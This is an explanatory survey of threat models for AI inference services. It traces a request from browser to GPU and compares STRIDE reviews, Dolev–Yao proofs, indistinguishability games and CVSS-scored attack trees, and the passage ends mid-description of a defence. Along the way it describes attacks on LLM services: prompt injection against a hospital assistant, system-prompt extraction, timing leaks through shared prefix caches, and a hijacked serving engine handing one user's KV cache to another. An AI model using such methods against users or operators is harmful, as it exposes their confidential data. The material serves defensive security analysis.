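# Formal threat models for AI inference systems: attackers, trust boundaries and residual risk

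## The parts of an inference system and the vocabulary of a threat model

An AI inference system is the set of programs and machines that runs a trained model on someone's input and returns the output. For example, a lawyer pastes a draft contract into a web page and asks for its weak clauses. The text travels to a data centre and passes through several programs that have nothing to do with AI before it reaches the graphics processors (GPUs) that hold the model. The answer comes back a few words at a time. A threat model sets down what an attacker can do to the system and what the system should withstand. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) describes it as an account of the attacker's resources, which are information, computing power and control of the system. The document is still the guidance of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which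 standardises the internet's protocols. It says a threat model also serves to put some threats openly out of scope, since an attacker with enough resources and persistence can break nearly any system. A threat model is formal when its terms are exact enough for a stranger to check a security claim against them, which depends on knowing where the data goes.

### From the client to the GPU and back

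The contract is in plaintext (unencrypted) on the lawyer's computer, where the browser, the operating system and any browser extension with access to the page can read it. The browser encrypts the request with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind every https address, before sending it. Internet providers and anyone tapping the line see only ciphertext and the addresses, sizes and timing of the packets.

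Encryption usually stops at the operator's edge proxy, a server that accepts connections on behalf of the machines behind it. In llm-d, an open-source system for serving language models on clusters, this proxy manages connections, terminates TLS and forwards requests. Terminating TLS requires the decryption keys, so the proxy has the contract in plaintext, and whoever administers the proxy can read it. Next, a gateway (often the same program) checks the customer's credential, typically an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The gateway therefore holds both the credential and the prompt. Admission control then accepts or rejects the request.

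A large service runs many copies, or instances, of the model, and a scheduler picks one for each request. In llm-d, the proxy holds the request, queries a separate program called the endpoint picker, and forwards the original request to the instance the picker returns. The picker chooses based on load, priority and how much of the prompt each instance already has in its cache. Griffith (2026) traces a request through this arrangement in *How llm-d routes model inference traffic on Amazon EKS*, with the picker running in its own pod (a unit of deployment) in the cluster.

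A router needs the prompt itself to match it against caches. *Lodestar* (Lim, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow: the gateway tokenises the prompt, splitting it into the short pieces of text (tokens) on which a model operates, compares the result with an index of which prompt beginnings are cached on which instance, and routes the request accordingly. The endpoint picker in NVIDIA's *Gateway API Routing Architecture* also tokenises requests. Tokenising is reversible, so the router can read the contract just as the proxy can. The Lodestar router, which learns from experience, also records the delay of every token in a database, organised by request. A threat model should list this database because its records remain after the request ends, even if the text does not.

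The chosen instance runs a serving engine. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, consists of an API server, a core process for scheduling and memory, and one worker per GPU, so it runs six processes on a four-GPU machine. All six are on the plaintext side of the encryption. The engine handles a request in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. Decode then produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. For each token, the engine stores arrays of intermediate results, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

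Three features of this stage matter for security. First, engines process many customers' requests in the same pass over the model. One long prefill in a batch raises the latency of every request in it (*Simulate Before You Scale*, 2026), so customers who never see each other's text still affect each other's timing. Second, some operators run prefill and decode on separate machines. According to *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), this raises GPU utilisation but requires moving KV state between the machines, so an internal network link carries data derived from the prompt. Third, the cache can stay in GPU or CPU memory after the answer is complete, which is why *Simple is Better* (2026) calls serving stateful. Keys and values are not text, but the engine computes them from the text, so the cautious choice in a threat model is to treat them as prompt data.

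The answer returns in pieces. The engine turns each new token back into text, and the gateway relays it in plaintext to the proxy, which encrypts it for the lawyer's browser. An observer on the network sees a series of encrypted packets, each holding a token or a small group of tokens.

Some machine has to hold the contract in plaintext during inference, because the arithmetic needs direct access to the inputs and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives this reason and describes methods for computing on encrypted data as still too immature for the scale and speed required.

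### What there is to protect

| Asset | Security goal | Where the path exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Only the customer and the inference code can read them | Every stage from edge proxy to GPU, and the KV cache afterwards |
| Answers | The same | Engine, gateway, proxy; sizes and timing on the network |
| Model weights | Only authorised inference code can read them | Storage, host memory, GPU memory |
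| Credentials | Only the customer can use the account | Client and gateway |
| Correctness of the answer | The stated model produced it from the customer's own prompt | Router, engine, stored weights |
| Availability | Customers get answers in reasonable time | Admission control, shared batches, shared cache memory |

Different parties hold these goals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the model owner, who wants to keep the weights secret, from the data owner, who wants to keep the prompts and answers secret, and from the service provider, who wants to assure both that it can see neither the weights nor the data. Protecting the weights does not by itself protect the prompts, because the data take different routes and need separate designs. An ordinary customer can also threaten availability. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) studies an attacker who has only public API access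 and slows the service for others on the same hardware.

A single row of the table can cover several goals. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), which examines consumer model-serving software, distinguishes whether a model file is safe to load, how long prompt data remain recoverable in memory, whether anything writes them to disk, and whether one client can reach another's state. Meeting one of these goals does not guarantee the others. For example, a program may erase a prompt from memory while a wrapper around it saves the same prompt to a file.

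### The terms

An *adversary* is the attacker as defined in the threat model by goal, knowledge and capabilities. One adversary for the lawyer's service is another *tenant*, a customer who shares the same machines. This tenant wants to know whether a certain clause appears in the contract, knows the standard template for such contracts, and can send prompts. A *capability* is one action or observation available to the adversary in the threat model, such as reading packet sizes on the lawyer's network, sending chosen prompts, or logging in to a GPU host as administrator. Rescorla and Korver divide attacks on a network into passive ones, which only read traffic, and active ones, which also write it. For the machines themselves, *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, uses four increasing levels of access: remote use of an API, administrator rights over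 software, the ability to read hardware performance counters, and physical possession of the machine. A service that is secure against a remote customer may be insecure against someone with physical possession of the server.

A *security goal* is the property that should hold against the adversary. An example is "An observer who reads all traffic between the lawyer and the edge proxy cannot learn the words of the contract", which a reviewer can dispute. "Prompts are confidential" is not yet a security goal, because it is neither true nor false until someone names the adversary.

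An *assumption* is something a threat model takes as true without defending it. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), a defence against timing attacks on shared caches, assumes a secure operating system and working transport security and authentication. Its adversary may open several accounts, choose and replay prompts, time every token of its own answers and force old entries out of the cache, but cannot read other users' prompts or inspect the cache directly. The threat model excludes hardware side channels and leaks through the number of tokens. Rescorla and Korver's default for internet protocols gives the attacker more power over the network, with nearly complete control of the channel, but assumes that both endpoints are uncompromised. (An attacker with full control of the network who still cannot break the cryptography is a *Dolev–Yao adversary*.) In inference, one endpoint is the operator's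 proxy, so this default treats the operator as trusted, which a customer might not notice.

A *trust boundary* is a line across which data or control passes between parties or components trusted to different degrees. An obvious one lies between the public internet and the edge proxy. Another, which network diagrams don't show, lies between two customers' data in a KV cache they share.

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must behave correctly for the security goal to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, not necessarily reliable. If the goal is to keep the contract from everyone outside the service, the base includes the proxy, the gateway, the endpoint picker, the engine, the operating systems and GPU drivers beneath them, and every employee with administrator rights. If the goal is only to keep it from eavesdroppers on the public network, the base is much smaller, roughly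 the TLS software and keys at the two ends.

*Residual risk* is what can still go wrong when every stated defence works as designed. Even if TLS works flawlessly, for example, the observer still learns roughly how long the lawyer's answer was. Rescorla and Korver, who require authors to describe such risk, use the term more broadly to include faulty implementation. The narrower usage suits a formal model better because it separates failed assumptions, such as a buggy proxy, from risks the system never claimed to prevent.

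### What the main mechanisms do

TLS builds a secure channel between two endpoints. In the handshake, they agree on fresh keys and the server proves its identity, usually with a certificate. TLS then splits the data into records and encrypts and authenticates each one. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, is designed to provide server authentication, confidentiality and integrity even against an attacker with complete control of the network. It does not hide the length of the data, and Rescorla warns that an observer can learn useful information from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Applications can pad their records to obscure sizes, but the standard leaves that to them, and strong protection adds delay and traffic. The channel ends at the proxy, so it does not protect the contract beyond that point.

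A *prefix cache* reuses the KV cache across requests. Many prompts begin with the same application instructions, long document or earlier conversation, and the engine can skip prefill for the part it has already processed. The prompts must match continuously from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. If two customers use an application whose instructions fill 2,000 tokens and then ask 50-token questions, the second request needs prefill for little more than its own 50 tokens. Yan and Zhang report that prefix caching usually reduces latency by up to 73%. In their tests, defences that isolated cache entries raised ordinary users' median wait by roughly 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. They were promoting an alternative to isolation, so the second figure may somewhat overstate the benefit of sharing, but isolation almost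 certainly does slow responses. Sharing also creates a weakness, because a faster answer can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Services stream tokens because decode produces them singly and people dislike waiting. The delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer is the *time to first token* (TTFT), which consists mostly of queueing and prefill; the gaps after it are inter-token latencies (ITL). For an answer of *N* tokens,

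total time = TTFT + ITL₂ + ITL₃ + … + ITL_N.

With a TTFT of half a second and 400 tokens arriving 20 milliseconds apart, the whole answer takes about 8.5 seconds. Streaming lets the lawyer start reading after half a second. It also reveals the size and timing of each piece to anyone observing the network, whereas a single finished reply would reveal only one size and one delay.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is meant to protect the plaintext behind the proxy. It is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read, and the hardware disables debugging and tracing inside it. Inference is harder to protect this way because most of the computation happens on a GPU, which is a separate device. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can form their own TEE. The data then either travels encrypted straight to the GPU or passes through a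 second TEE on the main processor, which decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the GPU. If the GPU lacks this feature, an operator can attach it to the processor's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that the data then travels between the two devices unencrypted.

*Remote attestation* lets a customer check that the isolation is in place. The hardware computes hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them, together with a public key generated inside the TEE. This signed statement is the *evidence*. The customer's software verifies the signature, compares the hashes with those of the program it expects, and encrypts the prompt to that key, so the proxy and gateway relay ciphertext they cannot decrypt. *Attested TLS* combines these steps with an ordinary TLS connection. Encrypting the prompt reduces performance, because an endpoint picker outside the TEE can no longer match the prompt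 against caches. Attestation also doesn't show that the program is harmless, since a hash only identifies it. Somebody still has to audit the source code and confirm that the running binary came from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model owner alone builds the binary, the customer cannot rule out an added function that reveals the data.

### Where the models part

Everyone who writes a threat model for inference has to trust something, but people disagree about what. A customer with a contract and an audit report may accept all of the operator's infrastructure as the trusted computing base. Another will accept only attested hardware, and so relies on the chip maker, which Banerjee and colleagues list among the parties able to plant a backdoor. It is an open question whether it is reasonable to trust a company one can sue rather than a chip one cannot inspect.

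People also disagree about what counts as a leak. One approach is to write down a *leakage function*, an explicit list of what the adversary may learn, such as the length of the answer and the arrival time of each packet, and claim that nothing else leaks. But if the lawyer asked a yes-or-no question, the length may reveal the answer. Another approach is to measure the adversary's *advantage*, which is how much better it does than guessing. If the adversary must tell which of two equally likely prompts the lawyer sent, and is right with probability *p*, the advantage is 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for coin-flipping, 0.5 for being right three times in four, and 1 for always being right. There is no agreement on how large an advantage is tolerable.

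A reviewer also has to decide which evidence should be persuasive, and how much of the lawyer's actual service each kind covers. A mathematical proof covers the system as modelled, a laboratory test covers the attacks that somebody thought to try, a signed attestation covers which code was running, and an auditor's report covers what the auditor saw on the days of the visit.

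## Four ways to state an adversary

Product engineers, cryptographers, risk analysts and machine-learning researchers each developed their own way of specifying an adversary, and all four conventions now appear in papers and design documents about inference. They overlap only partly. Design reviews routinely include an administrator who reads logs, but cryptographic proofs usually leave that attacker out. A proof can also rule out attack sequences that nobody in a design meeting would think of.

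### Design review

A design review starts from a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's programs, data stores and outside parties, with an arrow for each movement of data between them. The reviewer marks the trust boundaries that the arrows cross. AI Village's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* begins with a level 0 diagram, the coarsest kind, with only a few elements. For the lawyer's service, a level 0 diagram might contain the browser, the edge proxy, the gateway, the engine and the cache.

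The reviewer then takes the arrows one at a time and asks about six types of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. For the arrow from the gateway to the engine, the questions might be these:

| Threat type | Question |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can another program in the cluster pose as the gateway and submit prompts? |
| Tampering | Can anyone change the contract on its way to the engine? |
| Repudiation | If an administrator alters a request, will a record show who did it? |
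| Information disclosure | Who besides the engine can read the prompt on this link? |
| Denial of service | Can one customer's requests fill the engine's queue? |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a malformed request give its sender control of the GPU host? |

If the two programs authenticate each other and encrypt the link, the answers about spoofing, tampering and disclosure are short. Repudiation may take longer, because encryption does not record who changed what.

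The method's appeal is its breadth. It needs no mathematics, it can be used before anyone has written code, and it requires people to examine even the dull internal links. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* uses it to analyze eavesdropping, attacks on the model itself and manipulative prompts together for a medical assistant, on the grounds that a real attacker may combine all three.

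Reviewers usually want to rank the threats they find. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, applied STRIDE to four typical deployments, and scored each threat with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale from 0 to 10 that combines how easy an attack is with how much damage it does. For an application that calls a model in the cloud, getting the application to run malicious code written by the model scored 7.1. Impersonating a user and abusing badly isolated shared infrastructure both scored 6.4, a malicious insider 6.3, and spoofing the server 5.1. The scores depend on design choices. For example, impersonating the user drops to 5.0 when the model runs on the user's own device, where the adversary needs physical access or malware.

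Moia and colleagues offer the scores as reference points, not exact measurements, and the ratings do depend on the method. CVSS rated none of their catalogued threats critical, while the OWASP Risk Rating rated six critical, including the theft of a user's API key, which CVSS rated medium. CVSS also gives a malicious insider the same score whether the model runs on the company's own machines or a cloud provider's, although Moia and colleagues think the threat is more likely at the provider, where more people have access. A customer deciding whether to trust an operator needs to know about that difference.

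### Adversaries for proofs

Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, built a formal model because they thought informal arguments for a protocol's security were too prone to error. Their attacker, whom they call a saboteur, can obtain any message that crosses the network, can start conversations as a legitimate user, and can be someone other users start conversations with. The model assumes perfect encryption, so nobody can decrypt a message without the right key. It also assumes that nobody can tamper with the directory of public keys.

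Their examples show what such an attacker can do without breaking any cipher. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message that only Bob can decrypt, with her name on the outside, and Bob's program acknowledges it by sending the text back, encrypted for whoever the outside name identifies. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and sends it on. Bob's program then returns the text encrypted for the saboteur. Putting Alice's name inside the encryption, next to the text, fixes the protocol. But if the designer then adds another layer of encryption around the text, the protocol is insecure again. The saboteur can now wrap an intercepted reply in a new message that carries his own name, and Alice's program, which follows the protocol correctly, removes a layer of encryption for him. After doing this twice, he can read the text.

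Dolev and Yao proved that a protocol consisting only of layers of encryption and decryption is secure if and only if it meets two conditions. Its messages must always carry at least one layer of encryption for the sender or the recipient, and no participant's reply may apply that participant's own decryption without also applying their own encryption. A program can check both conditions. This kind of result is useful because it covers every sequence of moves the saboteur could make, including attacks nobody has thought of.

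An inference service could repeat the 1983 mistake. Suppose the lawyer's software encrypts the contract to a key inside a TEE, the gateway relays the ciphertext, and the TEE encrypts its answer to whichever customer key arrives with the request. If nothing ties that key to the ciphertext, someone at the gateway can forward the lawyer's ciphertext with their own key and receive a readable list of the contract's weak clauses. A Dolev–Yao analysis finds this kind of flaw, and researchers now automate the analysis with tools such as ProVerif, including for attested TLS.

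Indistinguishability games can express that an observer has become 70% sure of something. The Dolev–Yao model can't, because its adversary either knows a secret or does not. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) defines such a game for a program that disguises the sensitive parts of a prompt before an untrusted model provider sees it. The game below adapts that one to a whole inference service.

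1. The system generates its keys and secretly tosses a fair coin, *b* = 0 or 1.
2. The adversary chooses two prompts, *P*₀ and *P*₁.
3. The system applies the leakage function *L* to both prompts. If *L*(*P*₀) ≠ *L*(*P*₁), it refuses the pair.
4. Otherwise it serves *P*_b, and the adversary observes whatever its capabilities allow, such as the encrypted packets and their timing.
5. The adversary outputs a guess, *b*′.

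The adversary's advantage is the measure defined earlier, now with an absolute value:

Adv = |2 Pr[*b*′ = *b*] − 1|.

The absolute value covers an adversary who is wrong more often than right, since it could do better by reversing every guess.

Without step 3, nearly every system would fail, because the adversary could choose a one-word prompt and a hundred-page prompt and tell them apart by size. The leakage function *L* therefore determines which comparisons the security claim covers. Suppose *P*₀ and *P*₁ contain the same contract but end in different questions of equal length, and the answers are "Yes" and "No". The encrypted answers differ in size by one character. If *L* includes the size of the answer, the system refuses the pair, and the claim can be proved without covering this case. If *L* omits it, the game allows the pair, the adversary is right every time, and the claim is false.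 An observer on the lawyer's network learns the answer either way, and *L* determines only whether that counts as a broken claim or an acknowledged leak.

The leakage can be very large. In one of Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' examples, a program blanks out the number in "My age is 26". The leakage function outputs "My age is []", which is the entire prompt apart from the number. An advantage of 0 would then mean that the provider learns nothing about the age but reads everything else. They acknowledge this and leave what a reader could infer from the surrounding text to future work. In an inference service, the length of an answer depends on random sampling as well as on the prompt, so step 3 has to compare the distribution of leakage under each prompt, whereas the original game compares two fixed values.

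Few real systems limit an adversary's advantage to exactly 0, so proofs usually give an upper bound on it. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to hide prompts from a cloud provider, considers only adversaries with realistic computing power (probabilistic polynomial-time adversaries). Its bound depends on a security parameter, roughly the strength of the cryptography, and on how many masked samples the adversary has seen. A reviewer should look for that count, because an adversary who sees more samples may do better.

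Games also work without cryptography. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), the adversary sends a fixed number of queries to a model that holds a secret, reads its harmless-looking replies, and tries to infer a property of the secret. The game relies heavily on the assumption that the deployment's instructions name the particular value to protect.

### Attack–defence trees

An attack tree has the adversary's goal at its root and the steps towards it as branches. For the lawyer's service, the root might be "someone outside the firm learns a clause of the contract". The branches below it are alternatives, such as taking over the lawyer's account, bribing an administrator or probing the shared cache. To probe the cache, the adversary must first open an account, then get requests onto the instance that served the lawyer, and then time the answers to those requests. An attack–defence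 tree adds defences, such as a separate cache for each customer, to the steps they hinder.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) turns such trees into a method for choosing defences. Its test case is a hypothetical hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can reach health records and outside tools. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew a tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to the system. Each attack path has preconditions (how the adversary gains a foothold), an execution step (the attack itself) and an impact, which is recorded once, at the root of the tree.

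They score the ease of each step with the exploitability part of CVSS,

*E* = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The four factors stand for how close the adversary must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. A simple attack over the network that needs no privileges or user action scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89, the highest possible value. Nagaraja and Bahsi gave each step the ratings of a similar, publicly recorded software flaw. The tree uses the highest score where the adversary has a choice of steps, because the adversary will pick the easiest, and the lowest where it needs all of them.

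The main worked example is prompt injection, in which text fed to the model overrides its instructions. The adversary first needs control over what reaches the model. Infecting a user's computer scored 3.89, hijacking an account or being a malicious authorised user 2.84, intercepting the web session 2.22, and stealing an API key 2.07. The injection itself scored 3.89, the same as the highest of these, so the whole path did too. Adding an impact of 3.60 for corrupted medical advice gives a CVSS score of 7.5, rated high.

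They then applied defences and recalculated. Protecting only the easiest entry point achieves little, because the adversary moves to the next easiest, at 2.84. Protecting all five, with measures such as stronger logins, monitoring software on users' computers and narrower permissions, lowers the path's score to 1.62. Adding only guardrails around the model, such as a strict separation of instructions from data, lowers it to 2.22. Combining both sets of defences and adding a human who approves high-impact actions gives 1.62 again. This last control does not lower the score and is the most expensive on their cost scale of 1 to 4, where the guardrails range from 1 to 3. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see a place for a human approver as a last resort.

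Attack trees are most useful for deciding how to spend a limited security budget. A team can use one to compare a login system with a prompt filter, which a STRIDE table or a cryptographic proof would not help it do, and to see where further spending stops making a difference.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out a convention for machine-learning experiments. It followed years in which researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model makes a mistake) and others quickly showed that most of the defences did not work. The paper requires a threat model to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, so that an experiment could disprove the claim made for a defence. A claim that prompts are confidential does not meet this requirement if it names no adversary.

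Carlini and colleagues attach several rules to the scheme. An evaluation must assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. The defender may keep information such as a key secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The evaluation must include attacks designed against this defence, since older attacks may fail for trivial reasons. A critic's attack that exceeds the adversary's stated capabilities may be valuable research, but it doesn't break the defence, because the defenders never claimed to stop it.

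A recent example from inference is *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which tests a filter called AdvGuard. The adversary is a remote client trying to extract the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model. It can send queries and read the replies, but has no access to the model's weights, training data or internal states, or to privileged side channels. The evaluation assumes that every request within its scope passes through the filter, and does not rely on the model to keep the secret. According to the paper, a reduction in measured leakage does not establish formal confidentiality.

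Statements like this can use the game's measure. For the lawyer's service, one might read: "A tenant who knows the serving software and the contract template, and may send 1,000 prompts a day and time its own answers, cannot gain an advantage above 0.05 in telling which of two clauses the contract contains." For an adversary that is close to guessing, the standard error of the measured advantage over *n* independent trials is about 1/√*n*, so an experiment needs roughly 1,600 trials for an advantage of 0.05 to be two standard errors above zero. An evaluation with 100 trials could easily miss an advantage that small.

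Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, objected that such statements were often too crude. Papers described attackers as "white-box" (knowing everything) or "black-box" (knowing little), and the meaning of "black-box" varied between papers. The 2018 paper's FAIL model grades the adversary on four scales: which input features it can read, how much it knows of the learning algorithm, which training instances it has, and its leverage, meaning which features it can change. The model was devised for attacks on classifiers, but it adapts readily to inference. An eavesdropper might read packet sizes (features), know which model the service runs (algorithm), have recorded its own conversations with the same service as examples (instances), and be unable to alter any traffic (leverage). A reviewer can question each entry separately.

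### Objections and replies

The obvious objection to design review is that it finds only the threats somebody lists. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of an image-cropping tool that Google introduced in Android in 2018. Researchers discovered in 2023 that the cropped-out part of the picture remained in the file. Anyone would have recognized this as a flaw, but apparently nobody had thought to check for it.

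One reply is to improve the list. Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* is a second mnemonic, for threats specific to language models. According to *Why PHANTOM-B?*, it was the subject of a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Shostack applies it to the programs that run the model and pass prompts to it, keeps STRIDE for the whole system, and maintains that ordinary data-flow diagrams need no extension for AI components. That last claim seems too optimistic for shared inference, because the diagram has no arrow between two customers who share a cache, and a reviewer who checks only the arrows will miss the timing leak. A simple fix is to add an arrow wherever one party's actions change what another party can observe, but the original objection still applies because the reviewer has to know to add it.

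Proofs have the opposite weakness. They cover every attacker in the model, including those nobody has imagined, but no attacker outside it. Böhme's main example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof established, among other things, that one program could not read another's secrets. Spectre, an attack that appeared four years later, infers secrets from tiny differences in execution time. The proof was correct, but its model left out how long instructions take. The inference game above has the same gap if step 4 omits something that the real adversary can see, and a reader who looks only at the bound will not notice.

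Böhme accepts that no proof about a model can guarantee the security of a physical system, and proposes to narrow the gap one counterexample at a time. When someone defeats a verified system, its developers should repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, then look for the next counterexample. After Spectre, this means requiring that execution time not depend on secrets, although he cautions that many processor optimisations could violate this requirement. Cryptographers have also narrowed part of the gap by proof. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) built an idealised library that works like the Dolev–Yao model and proved an implementation of it secure against active attackers. Their result justifies assuming perfect encryption for protocols that use the library, but it does not help with timing or with an operator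 who holds the keys. The most useful response is to list both as conditions of the theorem.

Risk is ordinarily probability multiplied by harm, but attack trees rarely come with reliable probabilities. Nobody knows, for example, how likely someone is to bribe a particular administrator this year. Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability ratings instead, but a path that scores 3.89 is not necessarily twice as likely as one that scores 1.95. Also, a chain of five steps that each score 3.89 scores 3.89 overall, even though each additional step is another chance for the attack to fail.

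Another of their rules understates the risk to a defender when there is a tie. The difficulty of the execution step depends on whether most of the entry points are hard or easy to exploit, and a tie counts as hard, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call conservative. In one of their examples, the adversary has two easy ways in and the defender closes one. The formula lowers the score of the next step from 2.84 to 1.62, although an adversary who uses the other entry point faces the same task as before. This does not affect their result for prompt injection, because the 1.62 for protecting all five entry points comes from the entry points themselves.

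Many of their paths, across all three goals, also get the same overall score of about 7.5. They reply that the score is mainly for comparison, and that what matters is how far a defence lowers it and where in the tree the difficulty lies. This is a fair argument for using trees to choose between controls, but it doesn't support quoting 7.5 as the risk of running the service. They also concede that CVSS version 3.1 cannot represent effects specific to shared inference, so they had to approximate them.

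A deeper criticism is that real attackers do not consider every path. Allodi and Etalle (2017), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, point to data showing that attackers exploit only a fraction of the tens of thousands of known vulnerabilities. Kits sold to criminals contained three or four exploits each, and attackers reused the same ones for almost two years. Allodi and Etalle propose modelling the attacker's costs. In their two-stage example, the target is worth *V*, the first stage yields a share α of it, and the second stage costs *C*₂, succeeds with probability *p*, and loses value at rate δ over the time *t* that it takes. The attacker continues only if

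*p*(1 − α)*V*e^(−δ*t*) > *C*₂.

With their values of *p* = 0.8, *V* = 1,000, δ = 0.8 and *C*₂ = 200, and assuming α = 0.2, the second stage is unprofitable if it takes longer than about 1.5 units of time. By this reasoning, an attacker who has broken into the lawyer's gateway might sell the API keys found there and never attempt the GPU hosts. But the model replaces one unknown probability with several unknown quantities, and cheaper attack tools would change the answer. It is more useful for identifying which kinds of attacker would try a path than for predicting how many will.

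Capability statements can go wrong by describing attackers who don't exist. Work on image recognition often assumes that the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that few real threats fit this assumption. They defend it because it is exact enough to measure, and because a system that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. Suciu and colleagues argue, however, that overestimating the adversary gives an inaccurate picture of the danger. They found that an existing attack worked less well once the attacker's knowledge was limited in several ways at once.

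Both positions are reasonable, and which one matters depends on how the experiment turns out. Suppose a researcher tests a shared cache against a tenant with unlimited free queries and no competing traffic to blur the timing. If the defence holds, it should also hold against every weaker tenant with the same kinds of access. If it fails, the attack might still not work for a real customer who pays for each request, runs into rate limits and shares the machine with hundreds of others. To find out, the researcher has to weaken the adversary one capability at a time and report when the attack stops working.

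## Models that trust the operator

Many threat models for inference do not count the operator as an attacker. The argument is that customers already depend on the operator and have some protection against it. The lawyer's firm has a contract with the operator, can sue if the operator misuses the draft, and already relies on it for billing and uptime. An operator caught reading contracts would also lose other customers. These pressures do not constrain outsiders, rival customers or faulty software, so on this view the threat model should concentrate on them. Treating the operator as hostile would also interfere with its work, because it needs to see requests to route them by cache, investigate abuse or refuse harmful ones.

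Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) clearly state such a model in *Language Model Security Modules*. Their framework lets an operator attach detectors to a model's internal activations and block answers that the detectors flag. The attacker is a user who knows exactly how the framework works, can write any prompt and can send many requests at once. The attacker wins if the service releases an answer that the operator's policy prohibits, or if the decision about one person's request relies on data from another's. Zhang and colleagues trust the operator to configure the service as intended, and assume that nobody has compromised the model, the serving engine or the detectors. They exclude attacks on the serving system itself and attacks that only reduce availability. The defence protects the operator, so it would make no sense to treat the operator as hostile.

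A threat model that assumes an honest operator can still expose serious faults. Serving engines move requests around within a batch as others finish, so a detector that stores its evidence by batch position may apply it to the wrong user's request. When Zhang and colleagues removed the code that ties evidence to its request, the system released 878 responses under ordinary batching to harmful benchmark requests that the same policy otherwise refused.

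### What the internet's default leaves unsaid

Papers often take the same position without arguing for it, by adopting the default threat model of RFC 3552, in which Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker controls the network but has not compromised the computers at either end. They trust those computers because protecting a conversation when one of them has been compromised is "extraordinarily difficult", though they add that a good protocol can still limit the damage. This assumption is sensible for protocol designers, who cannot repair the machines that will run their protocols.

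An inference paper that specifies only "a standard network attacker" implicitly treats the edge proxy as trusted, but leaves open whether the gateway, the engine and the logs behind it are trusted too. Readers tend to assume that the whole service is the endpoint, which adds every administrator and software library to the trusted computing base. The standard model also doesn't cover another tenant who sends well-formed requests over their own connection and never touches the victim's traffic.

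Applied consistently, the default threat model would be stricter than the version used in most papers that borrow it. It covers any exchange between two machines, including the link that carries KV state from a prefill machine to a decode machine. Authors who let the attacker control the public internet but treat the data-centre network as safe assume a weaker attacker inside the data centre, and should say so. Rescorla and Korver caution that a firewall that discards packets with forged internal addresses does nothing against an attacker already inside it.

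Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, proposed widening the default threat model. They argued that protocols often need to protect against endpoints that are compromised, malicious, or pursuing interests that differ from the user's. An operator that keeps prompts for longer than its customers would like has such differing interests, even if it breaks no law. Contracts are a good reason to trust the operator on retention periods or the use of prompts in training, but a much weaker one when machines are compromised, because a promise of confidentiality does not fix a security bug.

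### Distrusting the serving engine

A stricter model trusts the operator's operating system but not the serving engine. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, assume that an attacker may control the engine completely, citing the engine's size and pace of change. vLLM has 146,000 lines of code, 31 recorded vulnerabilities and 7,500 code changes in the past year, and it loads 244 software libraries.

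Ordinary monitoring would miss the theft in their example attack. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which perform operations such as matrix multiplication. The engine, running on the main processor, picks each kernel and specifies where in GPU memory its inputs are. Shi and colleagues used a known flaw in older versions of vLLM to run their own code inside the engine. They then replaced the function that looks up a request's KV cache with one that always returned the first request's cache. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same moment, and both received a reply greeting Alice. Every kernel was genuine, and Bob's reply reached him through the normal channel. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy attack, because a component with legitimate access acts on instructions from someone without that access.

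GIFT counters it by keeping plaintext from the engine. The lawyer's computer would tokenise the contract and encrypt each token with a key held only by the lawyer and a small trusted program, the monitor. The engine can still queue and batch the request, since neither task depends on what the tokens mean. The monitor runs in a separate virtual machine, has exclusive control of the GPUs, and records whether each segment of GPU memory belongs to a particular user or to the model. To run a kernel, the engine must send a request to the monitor, which handles it as follows.

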